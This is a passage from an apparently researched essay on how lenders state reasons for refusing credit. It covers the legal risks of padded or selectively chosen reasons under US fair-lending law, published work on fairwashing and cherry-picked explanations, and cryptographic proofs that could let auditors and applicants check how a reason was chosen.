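The lender also couldn't solve the problem by adding only conditions on features that its model uses. The 19-year-old has no missed payments, so the lender could narrow the income rule by adding "fewer than three missed payments". That condition is true and the model checks for it, but it counts in the applicant's favour, so it would be absurd to give it as a reason for refusal.

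A US lender that used FaithfulDefense to give reasons with irrelevant conditions would take a considerable legal risk, although none of this amounts to a ruling against the method. A lender that added noise to its explanations would face the same risk whenever the noise made the wrong factor look more important. An irredundant reason carries much less risk because every condition in it matters to the decision.

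### When the added condition is age

Zhong and colleagues use age in their example, which makes the risk worse. ECOA prohibits lenders from discriminating by age against anyone old enough to sign a contract, though it allows them to consider age in certain credit scoring systems. The CFPB's *Circular 2023-03* (2023) lists age alongside race, religion, marital status and other protected grounds.

If a lender gives "aged 20 or under" as part of its reason for a refusal but its model ignores age, it has described its factors inaccurately. If it runs the split model to make the statement true, it begins to consider a protected characteristic without improving any of its lending decisions, and it may have to show that the law allows this in its type of system.

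The refused 19-year-old could easily take the stated reason as an admission of age discrimination. The lender's best defence would be to say it would have refused anyone on that income, but doing so would reveal the rule it was trying to hide and concede that age was never a reason.

An owner can avoid this by not letting the method add conditions about age or the other protected characteristics. The broader objection, that renting wasn't a reason for the refusal either, would still apply.

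Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* opens by stating the aims of the US duty to explain a refusal. One of the main aims is to prevent discrimination, since lenders have less scope to discriminate when they know they must explain their decisions. Another is to show applicants where their credit falls short. Irrelevant conditions work against both aims.

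### What has changed in the United States since 2022

In Circular 2022-03, the CFPB said that a lender using complex algorithms can't excuse a failure to give proper reasons on the grounds that its technology is "too complicated or opaque to understand" (ABA Banking Journal, 2022). The 2023 circular dealt with the proper use of the sample forms.

Neither is in force. The bureau withdrew both on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, in a notice in the Federal Register (2025). It explained that it was cutting back enforcement and wanted to issue guidance only where this was necessary and reduced the burden on companies. It added that the withdrawals were not necessarily final.

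The withdrawals didn't change what lenders have to tell people. The bureau explains in *About Consumer Financial Protection Circulars* that circulars impose no legal requirements on companies. The duty to give specific and accurate reasons comes from ECOA and Regulation B, which the withdrawal notice left in place. Lenders may have less reason to fear the bureau, but state attorneys general and other federal regulators can also enforce consumer finance law. The National Consumer Law Center (2025) says consumers' lawyers can still use the withdrawn documents in court.

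The CFPB also amended Regulation B in April 2026. *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a summary by the Government Accountability Office, lists changes concerning disparate impact, the discouragement of applicants, and special credit programmes for particular groups, but none to the notices that refused applicants receive. A separate rule issued in May deals with data on small-business lending (Troutman Pepper Locke, 2026).

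The April rule may still make the stated reasons more important. It ends disparate-impact claims under ECOA, as PolicyRisk's *CFPB Tweaks Credit Rules to Fight Hidden Lender Biases* (2026) explains. These claims challenge practices that put a protected group at a disadvantage even though they apply the same standard to everyone. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which three other organisations joined, asks a court to intervene. If the rule stands, an applicant who suspects discrimination will generally have to show that the lender treated them differently because of a protected characteristic. The lender's stated reason may be their only evidence, and if it mixes real factors with irrelevant ones, they could sue over a nonexistent age limit or overlook a real one.

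## Whether anyone can check how the reason was chosen

Suppose the lender adds a third rule to its model, refusing anyone who lives in one of five postcodes. Most people there belong to the same ethnic minority, so the postcode acts as a proxy for ethnicity. Of the lender's 1,000 past applicants, 50 live in those postcodes. Forty of the 50 also earn under 5K, and neither of the older rules applies to the other ten.

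When one of the 40 applies, the lender tells the applicant that it refuses everyone with an income under 5K. This is true, and Zhong and colleagues would count it as faithful, because a faithful reason only has to contain one of the rules that applied. Their notice that there may be other reasons would also be accurate. But the applicant can't know whether the lender left out the postcode rule to protect its model or to avoid a discrimination claim, because the letter would be identical in both cases.

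The lender can't hide the postcode rule from everyone. Anyone it would have approved at a different address, like the other ten, must get a reason that mentions the postcode. A reason that left it out would also fit someone with identical details in another postcode. The lender approves that person, so the reason would have an exception and wouldn't be faithful. The lender can keep the rule from the 40 only because it would have refused them anyway. If one of them raises their income to 6K and reapplies, the reason for the second refusal will have to mention the postcode.

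A lender using FaithfulDefense might give an applicant the reason "living in one of five listed postcodes, renting, self-employed, and no dependants". If the applicant complains about the postcode, the lender can reply that it was one of the irrelevant conditions the method adds for secrecy. The lender couldn't use that excuse if it had stated the plain rule.

### Explanations chosen in the explainer's interest

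*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative settings, such as a company debugging its own model, from adversarial ones, where the explainer and the recipient have opposed interests. Its main example of an adversarial setting is a refused loan. The applicant may use the explanation against the bank, so the bank wants one that nobody can contest, and it can choose from many. Bordt and colleagues trained a common type of black-box model on the German credit data and found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person. They argue that a complicated black box has no single true reason for its decision, so nobody can check the bank's choice against one.

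*Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, 2023) suggests that, besides hiding discrimination, an explainer might want to shift blame for a mistake, steer people towards something profitable, or put off applicants it doesn't want. In the last case it would give useful advice to the people it prefers and useless advice to the rest. A lender could do this with FaithfulDefense by stating the plain income rule to some applicants and adding three irrelevant conditions for others. Every reason would be faithful, and the model itself might treat everyone alike. Goethals and colleagues call explanations padded with superfluous features "spam explanations", and regard them as a step beyond picking among correct ones. FaithfulDefense pads its reasons by design, although for a different purpose.

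The best-studied abuse is fairwashing, which means making an unfair model look fair. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, wrote a program called LaundryML that imitates a black box with short lists of if-then rules. It looks for lists that minimise

(1 − β) × errors + β × unfairness + λ × number of rules

The error rate is the share of cases where the list disagrees with the black box. Unfairness is the difference between the shares of two groups that get a yes. The company chooses β and λ, which set how much fairness and brevity count. The program produces 50 lists for each setting, and a dishonest company can show an auditor whichever is most convenient.

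On census data, the black box had a gap of 13 percentage points between men and women. The best list had a gap of 5.8 points and still agreed with the black box on 90.8 per cent of people. Gender fell from the second most important feature to the last. On data about reoffending, the gap between racial groups fell from 17 points to 8, with 74.8 per cent agreement. LaundryML could also tailor an explanation to one person. For each of 2,634 women whom the census model had rejected, it found a list that also rejected her but showed no gap among people similar to her.

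*Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up, tested this on four datasets. It found imitations that were less than half as unfair as the original model and agreed with it on more than 92 per cent of cases in the census data, 96 per cent in bank marketing, 90 per cent in credit-card defaults and 81 per cent in reoffending. An auditor can't reliably catch such an imitation by testing it on new people, or after the company has updated its model. The imitations did about as well on people they weren't designed for, and one that agreed with a neural network on 95 per cent of cases agreed with three other types of model on 93 to 95 per cent.

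These numbers don't apply to faithful reasons because an imitation, unlike a faithful reason, can be wrong about some people and can leave out gender even for someone whose gender decided the result. Bordt and colleagues also expect much of their criticism not to apply to readable models, though they knew of no research on the question, and Goethals and colleagues saw no manipulation problem with such models at the time. The postcode example suggests this was too optimistic, at least when the owner keeps the model secret and gives out one reason at a time.

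The owner can still choose among many reasons. If 50 conditions besides low income are true of an applicant, the lender can add three of them to the income rule in 19,600 ways, and it may be able to start from other rules too.

### What recipients can learn by comparing reasons

Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, imagine a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour and gives them a different reason. They prove that someone with a single refusal from a remote service can't detect this kind of lie. The service decides using its real model, then invents a harmless model that would have decided this case the same way, and explains the invented one. The explanation fits both the person and the decision, which is all that the person can check.

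People can still disprove a false reason by comparing their results, but narrow reasons are harder to disprove because fewer people fit them. Among 100 applicants who pool their results, about 12 will earn under 5K and can test the reason "income under 5K", but only about one will fit "income under 5K, aged 20 or under, and renting".

Leaving a rule out of the letters does not make them contradict each other. If the 40 applicants compared theirs, the income rule would hold in every case. They would learn of the postcode rule only from one of the ten people refused because of it alone, and there is more than a one-in-three chance that a pool of 100 applicants includes none of those ten.

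Campaigners test a bouncer by sending people who differ only in the suspect trait. The same test would work on the lender if the testers would otherwise be accepted. Two people earning 4K will both be refused wherever they live, but two people earning 30K with clean records will get different answers if only one lives in a listed postcode. Copiers isolate rules in much the same way, and can also intersect the pooled letters to recover a rule. If the lender limits applications or screens out invented ones, it will obstruct campaigners as well as copiers.

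### What an auditor with access can check

An auditor who could see the lender's rule set would find the postcode rule in seconds. Bordt and colleagues argue that an examiner who can only query a model should ignore its explanations and test its decisions directly. Testing decisions is a good way to find discrimination, but it doesn't show whether the lender was honest with the people it refused.

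An auditor can check how the lender chose its reasons by listing the rules each person met and comparing them with the reason the person got. Suppose 40 people met both an income rule and a postcode rule, and the lender gave all of them income as the reason. If it had tossed a coin each time to choose between the two rules, the chance of this would be about one in a trillion.

The postcode rule fits 50 people and the income rule fits 120, so a lender that cared only about narrow reasons would often have started from the postcode rule. This counts against a lender that started from income, though it might say it was only protecting its model. For some applicants, the added conditions could make the income rule the narrower one, which the auditor can calculate. But Zhong and colleagues don't say how to choose between rules, so a lender that always starts from income is still following the published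 method.

Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) studied a similar problem in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*. Their results are more relevant to narrow reasons than the work on fairwashing, because each of their counterfactuals would change the decision. They call a counterfactual cherry-picked if it isn't the best one by the explainer's own criterion. In one experiment, the explainer claimed to prefer counterfactuals that changed the fewest features, but secretly avoided any that changed sex, relationship or marital status. An auditor who could rerun the whole procedure saw nothing wrong in the first 10 cases, but a better counterfactual existed in 8 of the first 100, so a small spot check could easily miss the cherry-picking.

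An explainer can also pick the criterion after seeing the options. In an example from the paper, a model refuses a loan to a 30-year-old woman who earns €25,000 in a temporary job. The counterfactual that changes the fewest features makes her a man who earns €28,000. If the explainer claims to prefer the smallest overall distance, the best counterfactual makes her a 31-year-old woman who earns €26,000 in a permanent job, and the explanation no longer mentions gender. Both criteria are respectable, so an auditor who is told only the second has little reason to object.

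Randomness makes the choice of reason even harder to check. Hinns and colleagues compared 100 pairs of runs. In each pair, one run could change any feature and the other couldn't change the sensitive ones. The restricted run needed fewer changes on average in 25 pairs, so an auditor can't tell from the number of changes whether the explainer excluded anything. With FaithfulDefense, an auditor would need a record of how the lender made its random additions and the full history of earlier reasons, in order, because the same applicant could get a different reason on a different day.

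Hinns and colleagues conclude that fixing the procedure in advance would help more than looking for cherry-picking afterwards. Goethals and colleagues call for independent auditors and, until there are agreed standards, a legal duty to disclose the explanation method and its settings. In the EU, the authorities and courts that already review trade secrets could do some of this checking, but probably only in disputed cases. Even with an audit, a lender could show the auditor one model and use another the next day.

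### Proving where a reason came from

Cryptography can tie the lender to one model without revealing it. The lender first publishes a commitment, a short string of characters computed from its rule set. Nobody can work out the rules from the string, and the lender can't later find a different rule set that matches it.

The lender then uses a zero-knowledge proof to show that a statement about the sealed rules is true without revealing anything else about them. In a standard illustration, a colour-blind friend doubts that a red ball and a green ball differ. The friend holds them behind their back, either swaps them or doesn't, and asks whether they were swapped. Someone who sees the colours will always know, but someone guessing would be right 20 times in a row only about once in a million. After enough rounds, the friend is convinced without learning which ball is red. For models, the prover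 usually sends a file that the recipient's computer can check.

Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, applied this to explanations, which they believe nobody had done before. Their system works as follows:

1. Before any customer applies, the owner publishes commitments to the model's weights and to a secret random number.
2. The customer sends in their details and a random number of their own.
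3. The two numbers together determine which altered copies of the case LIME will test, so the owner can't keep rerunning LIME until it gives a convenient answer.
4. The owner returns the decision, the explanation, and a proof that it ran LIME correctly on the committed model.
5. The customer's computer checks the proof.

For small neural networks trained on census and credit data, the owner needed at most about a minute and a half to produce a proof. The proof was about 13 kilobytes and took the customer 0.12 seconds to check. Producing a proof for a variant of LIME that first searches for the decision boundary took nearly five minutes. Yadav and colleagues see such proofs as fairer than relying on people to compare explanations, which puts all the work on customers and requires more answers than one customer can collect.

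Proofs take much longer for larger models. *zkComposer* (2026) reports that an existing system took 147.7 seconds to prove 64 tokens of a language model's output, which the model had produced in less than a tenth of a second. None of the four vendors examined in *Beyond Training* (2026) offers proofs of this kind. Proving time is less of an obstacle for a lender with a small model, especially in the United States, where it has 30 days to answer an applicant.

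ExpProof proves that the owner ran LIME correctly, but LIME's explanations can still be wrong. A company could also train a biased model to produce innocent-looking explanations, and the proof would still be valid. Yadav and colleagues say that preventing this requires a proof of training. *ZKBoost* (2026) provides one for XGBoost, a widely used program for boosted trees, by proving that a committed model came from a committed dataset. But the company may have chosen or forged the dataset, a kind of attack that *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) explicitly excludes from its guarantees.

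### What a proof would have to cover for a narrow reason

Nobody appears to have built a proof of this kind for FaithfulDefense. Proving that the reason is true should be fairly easy. The applicant can see that they meet every condition in the reason, so the lender only has to prove that the reason contains all the conditions of some rule in the committed rule set. The lender doesn't have to reveal which conditions those are.

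However, the lender could supply that proof to all 40 applicants without mentioning their postcode. To rule out a convenient choice, it would also have to prove how it selected the reason. It would need to publish its selection rule in advance, including how it chooses when several rules apply. It would also have to commit to its data, because support depends on whose records it counts. Otherwise, it could add or remove people until the reason it wanted came out narrowest. Since FaithfulDefense reuses old reasons, the lender would also have to commit publicly to one history for everybody and prove that it hadn't skipped an earlier reason that fitted.

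Proving that no other reason has lower support could take a lot of work. If three conditions must be added from a list of 50, the direct method is to count the people left by each of the 19,600 combinations. Proving that the conditions were chosen greedily is far easier, because it takes only 50 counts for the first condition, 49 for the second and 48 for the third, or 147 in all. A lender that wanted to offer proofs might therefore have to accept somewhat broader reasons.

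Even a complete proof would show only that the lender had followed its own rule for choosing reasons. The lender could announce in advance that it always states the income rule when that rule applies, knowing that this would keep the postcode out of most letters. Someone else would have to judge whether the rule for choosing reasons was acceptable.

A regulator could instead ask for a simpler proof, that none of the rules an applicant met uses a postcode or any other feature on an official list. The lender couldn't produce this proof for any of the 40, whatever reason it had stated. A copier would learn only that the listed features played no part in a particular refusal. The list would miss some proxies. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, a 2026 paper on certifying secret models, describes proofs that a model is fair on a given test dataset. These could catch an unlisted proxy if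 the people in the test data resembled the lender's real applicants.
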